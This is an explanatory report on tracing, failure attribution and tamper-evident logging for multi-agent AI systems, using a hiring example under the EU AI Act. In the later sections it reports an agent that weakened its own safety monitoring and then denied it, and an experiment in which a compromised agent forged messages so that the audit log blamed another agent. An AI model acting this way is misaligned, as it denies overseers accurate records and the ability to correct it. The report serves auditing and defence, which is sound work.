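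OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for systems in real use where volume or sensitive data is a concern, partly because the employer can then restrict access to the documents more tightly than to the step records. But it has not yet defined a common format for the references. A provider that invents its own should make sure the references still work after an export. Otherwise, the employer's 24 step records will point to files on a server it does not control.

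Longer agent runs need more storage. Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs with thousands of steps. At 2,000 steps of 100 KB each, 10,000 runs a month would take up 2,000 GB, and an organisation might well look for ways to record less.

### What sampling loses

The usual way to record less is sampling, which means keeping the traces of only some runs. Operators of large websites do this because they handle huge numbers of similar requests and mainly want to know whether the service is fast and working. W3C lists several methods, including keeping a random share of runs, say one in 100, and deciding after a run has finished whether to keep it, based on its duration or result.

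Random sampling suits a website better than a hiring system. If the system traces one run in 100, there is a 99% chance that a rejected candidate's run has no trace. Sampling also misses rare faults. If the reading agent misreads the certificates of 30 applicants in a month, the chance that the sample includes none of those runs is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%.

Deciding after the run which traces to keep depends on knowing what to look for. A rule that keeps only runs with errors would discard the candidate's trace, because every step in it finished without an error. A rule that keeps only rejections would save her trace, but the employer could not then compare how the system treated rejected and successful candidates.

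The worst arrangement is for each agent to decide separately whether to record a run. If each of the four agents records half of the runs at random, only one run in 16, or 625 of the 10,000, has a complete trace. The flag at the end of the traceparent header is meant to prevent this by passing the first agent's decision to later agents, but it is only a recommendation, and the receiving software may ignore it.

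Sampling is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act. The problem arises under Article 12, because the employer's duty to keep logs does not cover a trace that the system never recorded. A system that keeps no record of most candidates can hardly help identify a risk to one of them, although a provider could argue that a sample is enough to monitor general trends. With 240,000 steps a month, or about one every 11 seconds, this employer does not need to sample whole runs. It could keep every step record and sample only technical details unrelated to the decision, such as the timing of each piece of a model's reply.

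### Where traces break

A trace can also lose steps unintentionally, most obviously where a run passes from one company to another. An outside service that verifies certificates may accept the run identifier, ignore it or replace it with its own. W3C allows a company to start a new identifier for privacy reasons but asks companies to do so as rarely as possible. A company may also have security reasons to start a new one, because an outsider could flood its service with requests marked for recording or reuse identifiers to make its records unusable.

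The employer's trace then ends with a question to the service, and the service's trace begins with the same question under a different identifier. Even if both traces are complete, nobody can match them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on shared identifiers and event formats so that each can hold its own part of the history. At a minimum, the recruitment system could save the service's reference number in the step record.

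Identifiers can also disappear inside one company. Dynatrace, a vendor of monitoring software, explains that routers and messaging systems do not automatically forward unknown tracing headers. If the reading agent puts its profiles into a queue and the queue drops the header, the scoring agent's software receives a request with no identifier and starts a new run, as the standard specifies. This produces two traces that each look complete, one ending after the profile and the other beginning with it. This is more dangerous than an obvious gap, because an investigator who opens the second trace may mistake it for the full run and conclude that the certificate had in fact expired. A simple safeguard is to check that no run begins with an agent other than the reading agent.

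Human approval can break the trace in the same way. In the example, five days pass between the score and the recruiter's decision, and the recruiter may work in a different program. Unless the system saves the run identifier with the waiting application, the approval and the letter will start a new trace.

Some companies record agents at a gateway, a single point through which all calls to models pass. This is convenient because they don't have to change each agent, but a gateway records only what passes through it. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, notes that planning, document searches and tools that run alongside the agent need their own tracing. In the hiring example, a gateway would record the profile in step 3 but might not record the text extraction in step 2 as a separate step.

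Memory that carries over from one run to the next is harder to trace. Suppose that in March 2028 the reading agent wrongly notes that certificates from a certain issuer show the expiry date first, then uses that note for hundreds of later candidates. Each candidate's trace covers only that candidate's run, so the cause is in a different trace from the error. To connect them, the system has to record each reading of the memory as a step, with the version of the note and the identifier of the run that wrote it. Wang and colleagues observe that when a memory store does not keep versions, someone has to infer which entry replaced which.

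Retention periods make this worse. If the employer deletes full logs after a year, the log of the March 2028 run will be gone by April 2029, while the note may still affect new candidates. An employer should therefore keep the record of how a note was created for at least as long as the agents can use the note, and then for as long as it keeps the traces of the runs that relied on it.

The most common gap may be that nobody switched on the recording of content. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, tracing libraries should not capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Apache Airflow, a program for running automated workflows, takes the same approach. Its *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* explains that Airflow records the model, the tool names, the time taken, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (the units of text a model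 processes), but records the text itself only if the user changes a setting.

The default is reasonable for privacy, but an employer that installs tracing to meet its legal duties without checking the settings could easily overestimate what it has recorded. For the rejected candidate, it would have all ten steps in the right order, with the model names and no errors, but not the two dates on her certificate or the profile that mixed them up. Switching the setting on after she complains would not recover that information.

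## How well step records locate the cause of a failure

Even with a complete trace, someone still has to identify which agent and which step caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. In the best results of late 2026 on long runs, AI models named the right agent up to 82% of the time but the right step only up to 39% of the time. An employer can therefore often use automated diagnosis to find which agent to examine, but the step it identifies is usually wrong.

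These figures come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), which used the Who&When benchmark. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) from 184 failed runs in which agents tried to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculations. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the run took at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and take up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

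The table gives the best results on Who&When and on TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from their recorded runs.

| Test | Failed runs in the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | 126 | 69% | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-designed system | 58 | 82% | 39% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 67% | 33% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested the models on only 28 of the hand-designed system's runs, so 39% is 11 runs, and one more correct answer would add almost four percentage points. The TraceElephant scores are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

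An older model that follows a good procedure can do about as well as the newest models given a simple prompt. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, but had it first reconstruct how information moved between steps. GPT-4o then found the right step in 50% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones. The paper also reports the 69% in the table, which is the result for an earlier method called CHIEF.

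### Why narrow roles should help

Dividing work among agents lets an auditor check each agent's work separately. In the recruitment system, the reading agent's only job is to turn an application into an accurate profile. An auditor can judge whether it did that job from the documents it received, the profile it produced and the description of its role, without knowing how the scoring works.

Each handoff in the candidate's run has its own question:

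- **Reading to scoring:** do the dates and qualifications in the profile match the documents?
- **Scoring to checking:** does the score follow from the profile and the job requirements?
- **Checking to the recruiter:** did the checking agent have the documents it needed, and did it use them?

Comparing the profile with the certificate reveals the misread date, and looking at what the checking agent received reveals the missing scan.

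Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing what each agent was supposed to do helps locate the step that caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues withheld the description of the system, including each agent's instructions and tools, the share of runs in which GPT-4o found the right step fell from 30% to 23%.

It is less clear that the work has to be divided among *agents*. TraceElephant includes 44 failed runs of SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, and treats its planning and tool-use modules as the components that could be at fault. With the full records, the same method found the right step in 30% of these runs and in 31% of the runs of each multi-agent system. The tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap would probably be larger if narrow roles made faults much easier to locate.

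### Checking one step at a time

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for small checks. It contains 148 traces with 1,987 step records, in which four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors. Most of the traces come from a multi-agent system that answers research questions, and 31 come from a single agent that fixes software. Models must find and classify every error, whether or not it caused the run to fail. In 2025 the best model got both the location and the type of error right 18% of the time on the research traces and 5% on the software traces.

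By May 2026 these scores had risen to 62% and 64%. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reached them in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately. GPT-5.4 checks whether a model call's output follows the instructions and its reasoning is sound, and whether a tool call achieved its purpose. A second set of checks covers the whole run to find patterns such as pointless repetition.

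The same model did far worse when it read each trace in one go:

| Share of flagged steps that really contained an error | Research traces (several agents) | Software traces (one agent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judging steps separately | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole trace at once | 29% | 7% |

This is strong evidence that narrow checks work better than a single reading of the whole trace. But the method did at least as well on the single agent, so its success seems to depend on having separate step records with their inputs and outputs, which can be obtained with or without several agents.

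The 82% is the share of flagged steps that were faulty, so it doesn't show how many errors the software missed. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of labelled errors found, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

Results from Sanayei and colleagues' own system, SAURON, show how much a clear question helps. The system receives a list of criteria for a task, for example that a total in a report must match the account data the agent retrieved. It then looks up the relevant records, checks every claim against its source and cites the evidence for each verdict. In 637 pairs of runs, one with a planted fault and one without, SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm in 2% of the clean runs. Planted faults may be easier to find than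 natural ones. Even so, software seems able to check reliably whether the expiry date in a profile matches the certificate, but not to identify which step caused a rejection.

An employer or provider can write such criteria for each handoff before anything goes wrong. Narrow roles probably help most here, since criteria are easier to write for an agent that only reads documents than for one that handles the entire application.

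### The counterfactual test

A run often contains several errors, and most of them may be harmless. To decide which one caused the failure, researchers use a counterfactual test, which means correcting one step and seeing whether the run then succeeds. Zhang and colleagues define it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is then:

`t* = the smallest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0`

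Everything before step t stays the same. If correcting any one of several steps would save the run, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the candidate's run, the decisive step is probably step 3, where the reading agent wrote that her certificate had expired. Only repeating the run with the correct date could confirm this.

The definition is not fully precise because it depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are also corrected, whereas Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the corrected step, including any mistakes the later agents make.

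The difference matters when either of two errors would be enough to cause the failure. For example, the scoring agent might also have rejected the candidate for a short gap in her career, which the job requirements allow. If someone corrected only the date or only the treatment of the gap, she would still be rejected because of the other error. No step is then decisive on Liao and colleagues' reading, even though the run contains two serious errors, whereas step 3 is decisive on Zhang and colleagues' reading.

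Two errors can also both be necessary for a failure. If the checking agent had received the scan but overlooked the date, correcting either agent's mistake would have saved the application. Who&When would attribute the failure to the reading agent, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues use a different rule for TraceElephant. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, they blame the later agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. They would therefore blame the checking agent here. An employer should fix both agents.

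### What the test costs

Running the counterfactual test properly takes a lot of work. In the recruitment system, each application takes 24 steps. To test each step, the investigator has to repeat it and every step after it, which adds up to 300 steps for one application. Running each test ten times brings the total to 3,000. The investigator also needs to know what the correct action would have been, and to have a safe copy of the system so that the tests don't send the candidate more letters.

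For this reason, many studies estimate the result instead. The labels in Who&When are experts' judgments of what would have happened. Liao and colleagues' method ends with what they call counterfactual verification, in which a model judges whether a repair would have worked, without anything being rerun.

Chen and colleagues tested a form of replay that uses less computation. A model suggests up to three possible causes, and the software replays the run to each one, changes the input to prevent the mistake, and observes the next three steps. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33%. The researchers stopped after three steps because many failures result from flaws in the system's design, and correcting one step often does not rescue the whole run.

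Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The final state of a database determined whether each run had succeeded, so they could check by replay whether some action had made success impossible. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. A checking agent that never asks for the missing scan fails in the same way, and the trace has no entry for the request it didn't make.

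### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

The step that caused a failure is harder to identify than the agent responsible, most obviously because there are more steps to choose from. Magentic-One has five agents but takes up to 130 steps, so a random guess finds the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time. A model can also identify the right agent without finding the actual error. Gemma 4B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues tested, identified the right agent in 61% of the long runs but the right step in only 7%. It may have learned little more than which kind of agent tends to fail.

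*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes how a long run typically goes wrong at a single step and the error then affects every later step. In the candidate's trace, the error began in the profile and carried through to the reason for her score and her letter. Liao and colleagues' method traces information backwards from the failure, then forwards again to see where each error began and whether a later agent corrected it. When they removed this tracing, the method found the right step in only 2% of the long runs.

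Worse, the decisive step may look reasonable on its own. "Safety certificate: expired 20 November 2024" is a normal profile entry, and the date does appear on the certificate. A reader can see the error only by comparing the entry with the text the agent had just read. A bad plan can be even harder to recognise, because it may not cause visible trouble until much later. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, automated diagnosis found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third.

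Failures are harder to locate in longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that the best method found the critical step an average of 34% of the time across several kinds of long run. On one set of software tasks, whose runs averaged 120 steps, the same method found it 24% of the time. The recruitment system's runs are much shorter, so its provider can reasonably hope for better results.

Knowing roughly which step caused a failure is often good enough. On the long runs in the Who&When dataset in 2025, one method found the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time. Getting that close would save a reviewer a lot of reading in a run of 100 steps but would be nearly useless in a run of ten.

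A model's internal activity may also contain information about the failed step that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the failed runs. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model found it in at most 14% when asked directly. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from regularities in the labels. An employer that rents a closed model usually cannot use this method because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

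### What fuller records add

The TraceElephant experiments also measure what the missing parts of a trace cost. Chen and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-4o, different versions of the records:

| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the agents and the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

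Locating the cause of a failure was harder without the inputs than without the description of the system. Chen and colleagues also re-examined Who&When, which contains only the agents' outputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases.

These numbers are a good reason for a provider to turn on input recording, at least for systems that make decisions about people. But even the complete records led to the wrong step in about 70% of the runs. Better logging makes diagnosis possible, but an employer should not expect it to be automatic.

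In this experiment the model also knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy fell to 59% in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 26% in identifying the step. An employer often lacks a correct answer too, because nobody has a definitive one for who should get a job. But once the candidate complains and sends in her certificate, the investigator knows what her profile should have contained.

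### Scores that may not carry over

Some published scores are much higher, but they come from easier or more familiar tests. *ASCon* (2026) reports that a small specialised model found the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 64% of the time on its main test, which is not Who&When. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports 82% for the exact step on kinds of task its model had not seen in training.

The second result is weaker when the agents are also new. *RecordRoute*'s model found the right step in 49% of all runs from unfamiliar agent frameworks, and a rule that always names the last step did equally well. A company that buys a diagnosis tool should therefore test it on failures from its own system.

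That simple rule was right between 67% and 96% of the time on the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, because of how the failures were labelled. When an agent gives up, no single action made success impossible, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, at the end of the run. The rule did hardly better than chance on failures where replay could confirm a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best such rule. Several published systems keep a clear advantage by that measure, but the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested showed no gain on runs where the agent gave up.

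All of these scores also apply only when someone already knows the run failed. That may not be obvious, since a wrongful rejection looks the same as a correct one. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether runs had succeeded, it classified 99% of them as failures, although about one in ten had succeeded.

### Failures that the handoffs create

Splitting a task among agents can itself cause failures. At each handoff, an agent may lose a document or misstate a result, or both agents may skip a check that each leaves to the other. If four agents make more mistakes than one, an employer may not gain much from being able to trace those mistakes.

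The MAST taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes 14 types of failure. They derived these from about 200 multi-agent traces, according to Madvil and colleagues. The types fall into three groups, which *Dittany* (2026) summarises as problems of specification and system design, alignment between agents, and verifying and ending the task. Problems of alignment between agents would not arise if one agent did the whole task.

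TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how much dividing work among agents contributes to failures. About half or more of the failures came from agents that dealt with the outside world, such as by browsing websites or editing code. A single agent would also have to do that work and could make the same mistakes. Agents that planned and coordinated the others' work caused between 18% and 29% of the failures. Some of those would also have occurred with a single agent, since it would still need a plan.

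There is little evidence that the extra agents improve results enough to justify using them. Deshpande and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, describe the performance gains over single agents as minimal. None of these benchmarks compares one agent with several on the same tasks while also measuring how easily a reviewer can find the faults. An experiment that did both would show an auditor whether the extra agents are worth using.

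The case for narrow roles still holds, although the objection seems right about the number of failures. Dividing the work caused the missing scan in step 7 of the recruitment system, but that failure is also one of the easiest to find because the handoff record lists what the checking agent received. The sensible response is to use as few handoffs as the task needs, and to record and check every one.

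### What a human reviewer could do with the same trace

The benchmarks can't directly show whether humans would score much higher than 39%, because the human labels are the answer key. They do show that experts find the work difficult. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and had to discuss those cases until they agreed. An expert working alone would presumably have got some of them wrong. In TraceElephant, the experts' first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

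For TRAIL, reviewers rechecked 63 traces and revised 5% to 6% of the step records. That suggests the labels are fairly consistent, although Madvil and colleagues found problems with them. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid input, and the annotators assigned the same mistake to the tool's step twice and to the model's step twice.

Careful human review also takes time. Labeling the Who&When runs took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Reviewing a TRAIL trace took nearly two hours, including checks by other reviewers. At two hours each, investigating one complaint is manageable, but investigating 30 similar complaints would take 60 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 applications that the employer receives in a month would take 20,000 hours.

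A reviewer at the company also has options that the models in these tests lacked. She can ask the candidate for the original certificate, call the organisation that issued it or ask the provider whether the reading agent has made this mistake before. If two causes remain plausible, she can report both, whereas the benchmarks require a single answer.

Automated diagnosis is more useful for analyzing many runs together than for reaching a final verdict on one. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak 2025 methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures when the results for all the long runs were added up. An employer could use the same approach to learn that the reading agent needs attention. For an individual complaint, it could have a model suggest a few suspicious steps and a person check them against the records. Confirming the error in step 3 only requires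 comparing two dates on the certificate with one line of the profile.

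## How to tell whether a log is true and complete

Every method for finding a faulty step assumes that the log is right. But an employer that has received a complaint has a motive to improve its records, and software can write misleading records without anyone intending it. Whether a log deserves trust depends on four properties, and a log can have any of them without the others:

| Property | How it could fail in the rejected candidate's log |
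|---|---|
| The entry names the right actor | The checking agent lowered her score, but the entry names the scoring agent. |
| Nobody has changed the entry | After she complained, someone altered the expiry date in the text extracted from her certificate. |
| Nothing is missing | The scoring agent rated her twice, and the log contains only the lower score. |
| The entry is true | The log records a recruiter's approval, but the software approved the rejection by itself. |

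A log entry can be true even if it records a mistake. The reading agent was wrong when it wrote that the certificate had expired, but an entry with those words is accurate because the agent did write them.

### Whether Article 12 requires protection against tampering

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events, but the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* has no rule on who may change or delete the records afterwards. By contrast, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, includes protection of audit information against unauthorised changes and deletion. A draft on agent identity from the internet standards body IETF (2026) requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that any change leaves detectable signs. The EU legislators could have added a similar requirement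 but did not, which is a good argument against reading one into the Act.

The argument for doing so is that Article 12(2) requires traceability, and it is hard to trace anything through a log that people can rewrite unnoticed. An employer that cannot rule out tampering will also find it harder to persuade an authority. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* goes further and argues that such a log has no evidentiary value. That is an overstatement, since courts often accept ordinary business records that someone could have edited. The piece's author is also developing a tool for signing logs, and so has an interest in the claim.

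According to VDE, the draft international standard on logging calls for rules on who can read, write or delete logs, and lets third parties access them only if they can guarantee, among other things, the logs' integrity. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data, including data in hiring logs, against unauthorised processing and accidental loss.

A court would therefore probably expect reasonable protection, such as restricted editing rights, but not a particular technique. The European Commission has not yet given its view on this, because its draft guidelines cover only classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

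### An experiment in which the log blamed the wrong agent

A log can name the wrong agent even if nobody edits it. Alzahrani and Alaskar showed this in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) with Connexin, a system they built for clinical research. Two agents, a worker and a reviewer, each ran in a container (an isolated environment for software) on a separate network. All their messages went through a relay, which checked whether the sender was allowed to send that type of message to that receiver and recorded the decision in a ledger. The system had passed its own checks before the experiment.

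The researchers then assumed that an attacker controlled the worker, for example through hidden instructions in a document it had read. They ran twelve tests 100 times each, first on the original system and then on one that tied each agent's identity to a secret credential:

| What the compromised worker tried to do | Successes, original system | Successes, improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Get around the relay or its routing rules | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
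| Act under a false or missing identity, or repeat an old message | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Read another agent's messages or mark them as handled | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Read the ledger or reach the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The original system used no credentials, so the test of sending a message without one applied only to the improved version.

A reader could not have noticed the errors in the original system's ledger. It listed all 100 messages that the worker forged in the reviewer's name as the reviewer's own, because the relay accepted the sender's name written in each message without checking it. When the worker marked another component's messages as handled, the ledger recorded 100 ordinary acknowledgements without showing who had made them, and it recorded nothing when the worker read another component's messages.

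Someone using this ledger to investigate an incident would have examined the reviewer's model, instructions and data and found nothing wrong. Alzahrani and Alaskar write that a wrong log that people trust is arguably worse than a missing one. In a hiring system, a similar flaw could lead the provider to retrain the scoring agent while the agent that actually changed the scores kept running.

The improvement took about 80 lines of code. The relay rejected any message whose credential did not belong to the named sender. It also refused repeated messages, let agents open only their own mailboxes, and blocked them from the ledger. The researchers also removed the agents' route to the internet. All 100 forgery attempts then appeared in the ledger under the worker's real identity, next to the name it had claimed.

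These protections add little delay. For small messages, the original relay added a median of 0.29 milliseconds compared with sending the message directly, and the improved relay added 0.53 milliseconds. The protections reduced the relay's throughput from 706 to 651 messages per second (8%) with 16 senders at once, and from 374 to 310 (17%) with a single sender. Neither reduction would matter to the employer with 10,000 applications a month. At five handoffs per application, the additional checks would take about 12 seconds a month in total.

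The experiment shows what a compromised agent could do, but not how often a real one would do it. The attacker was a script, no language model took part, and the messages were artificial. Repeating each test 100 times adds little, because a relay that trusts the sender's name will do so every time. The researchers tested only their own system, with two agents on one machine, so the results don't show how common the flaw is in commercial products. They assumed nobody had compromised the relay, and a stolen credential would still let one agent pose as another.

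The names in a log can also be wrong without an attack, for instance if a provider runs all four recruitment agents under one shared account. The IETF draft would prevent this by requiring each audit record to contain the agent's authenticated identifier and any person or system it acts for. Before buying, an employer can ask the vendor whether the name in each log entry comes from a credential or from the message itself.

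### A hash chain with three entries

A credential identifies the sender but does not stop someone from editing the log later. The usual way to make edits visible is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Ojewale and colleagues calculate it like this, with a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash for the first entry:

`hash of entry n = H(content of entry n + hash of entry n−1)`

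H computes the hash, which changes completely if even one character of the text changes. Real hashes are typically 64 characters long. With invented four-character hashes, part of the candidate's log could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text extracted from the scan: "Valid until 20 November 2029" | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | profile written: "expired 20 November 2024" | 7c1e | b04a |
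| 3 | profile sent to the scoring agent | b04a | e93d |

Suppose someone changes the year in entry 1 to 2024 after the complaint, so that the reading agent seems to have copied the date correctly. The hash of entry 1 is now 51f8, which does not match the stored 7c1e. If the person replaces the stored hash as well, entry 2 still contains the old one. Once the person has also recalculated entries 2 and 3, the log is consistent again and contains no sign of the change.

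The only remaining evidence is that the final hash is no longer e93d. Anyone who wrote down e93d in January can show that the log has changed, but cannot tell from the hash what it used to contain. A chain therefore gives weak protection against a person who controls the whole log, unless someone else has a copy of the original final hash.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, because every beginning of a valid chain is also valid. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the number of entries and the final hash outside the system.

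Another option is to include a secret key in the calculation, so that nobody without the key can produce valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this method detected all 500 alterations, of five kinds, in tests on ten-entry logs. This result is expected from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the software works. None of the tests removed the last entry or gave the attacker the key. An employer that has both the log and the key could still rewrite its own records.

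### Signatures, timestamps and outside copies

Other methods make it harder for the party that holds the log to rewrite it:

| Method | What it proves | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | the holder of a certain key signed exactly this entry | the key holder signed something false |
| Trusted timestamp | this content existed by a certain time | the content was already false at that time |
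| Final hash held by an outside party | nobody has changed the log since the outside party received the hash | the log was incomplete from the start |

A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, so an authority can verify the log without being able to forge entries, which a single secret key would not allow. Ojewale and colleagues suggest separate signatures for each writer or organisation. If the provider's software signs every entry with a key the employer cannot use, the employer cannot alter the log unnoticed, although the provider still could.

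To get a trusted timestamp, the employer sends a hash to an outside service, which returns a token confirming when it received the hash. The service never sees the candidates' data. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) names RFC 3161 as the established standard for such tokens. If the employer has its final hash stamped every night, it cannot rewrite the 10 January entries in September and get a January token for the new version. It could still change an entry on 10 January before that night's stamp.

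The outside party can be an auditor, a customer or a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. It has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains that an audit log run by the operator itself may reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator.

A plain chain also causes a privacy problem when an authority wants to see one candidate's entries. Depending on how the system calculates the hashes, checking the chain may require the content of the entries before and after hers, which concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains for the whole log. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the proof that an entry belonged to a log of 10,000 took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, and disclosed nobody else's content. Someone with full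 control of the machine could still rebuild the entire tree, so an outside party needs to hold the top hash here too.

Removing an old entry breaks a hash chain, but deployers can still meet their duty to delete personal data by erasing only the entry's content. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers a hash of each entry's content instead of the content itself, so it remains valid after the software erases the content at the end of the retention period. Anyone can recover short content from its hash by trying every possibility, such as all 101 scores between 0 and 100. The system should therefore add a random value to the content before calculating the hash, and delete that value with the content.

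### Why the agent should not write its own record

When asked what it did, an agent can leave things out or invent them, because its answer is more text from a language model. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The software around the agent is a better source than the agent's own account, because every model call and tool call has to pass through it. Zhang's system treats the agents as untrusted and has a separate program record what they do. For the rejected candidate, the entry for step 2 should contain the text the extraction tool returned, captured by the software at that moment. A later statement by the reading agent that it "checked the certificate" is much weaker evidence. The log can include such statements,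 and the agent's written reasoning, as long as it labels them as the agent's own.

The software around the model can also write a false log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the software that runs a coding agent so that in 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software also calculated a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified as valid in all 28 runs. The chain correctly showed that nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them, even though the records were false.

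Records can also lose information even when no one interferes with them. SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other, and nothing in the records indicated a gap.

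Even careful readers can't reliably tell whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. People caught fewer of the changes than either model. Groups of three, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

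### A second record from another writer

An independent second record worked much better than any reader of the log. Dai and colleagues used a separate program, outside the agent's software, to record all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this record with the agent's log to find events missing from the log. The comparison also exposed invented or altered entries, because these appeared only in the log.

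Using comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or altered content in 84 untouched records. The researchers also checked the second record against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and the two matched exactly.

Recording only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In another experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model and the agent's log, so both received the same false result. The record of processes on the machine exposed all 11 cases because it contained the original result. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact detection rates may not carry over to hiring, but the method does not depend on the subject of the task.

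None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, so a deployer that wants a second record will probably have to arrange one itself. A gateway for model calls could provide it, if the recruitment vendor does not control the gateway. But the second record would be another store of candidates' data, so it should contain only what is needed to compare the two records, such as hashes of the model's inputs and outputs.

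### Testing whether anything is missing

No log can prove its own completeness. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof, which also works for the recruitment system. Suppose that the employer wants to show that a recruiter approved every rejection in January 2028, and consider two possible versions of that month:

1. The system sent 300 rejection letters, and a recruiter approved each one.
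2. The system sent the same 300 letters and one more that nobody had approved, and left the extra letter out of the log.

The logs are identical, and every hash and signature is valid in both cases. A test that uses only the log must therefore give the same result for both, so it cannot confirm the employer's statement, which is true in one case and false in the other. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system with hash chains and outside copies, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

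Zhao's solution is to turn a general statement into a testable one before anyone looks at the records. The tester specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the necessary records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the employer, this could look as follows:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | a signed-in recruiter must approve each rejection before the letter goes out |
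| Scope | every rejection letter the recruitment system sent in January 2028 |
| Records | the recruitment system's log, approvals stored by a separate authorisation server, and the mail server's delivery log |
| Supported if | the delivery log is complete and every letter has a matching approval |
| Contradicted if | the system sent a letter for which a complete approval record contains no approval |
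| Otherwise | undecidable, and the tester names the missing record |

The approvals should come from a separate server because, if the recruitment system writes the entries itself, it can record an approval that no recruiter gave. Under the IETF draft, a click in the agents' own interface counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a permission that an authorisation server issued. Even then, the record shows only that someone approved the rejection from the recruiter's account, not whether she understood the case.

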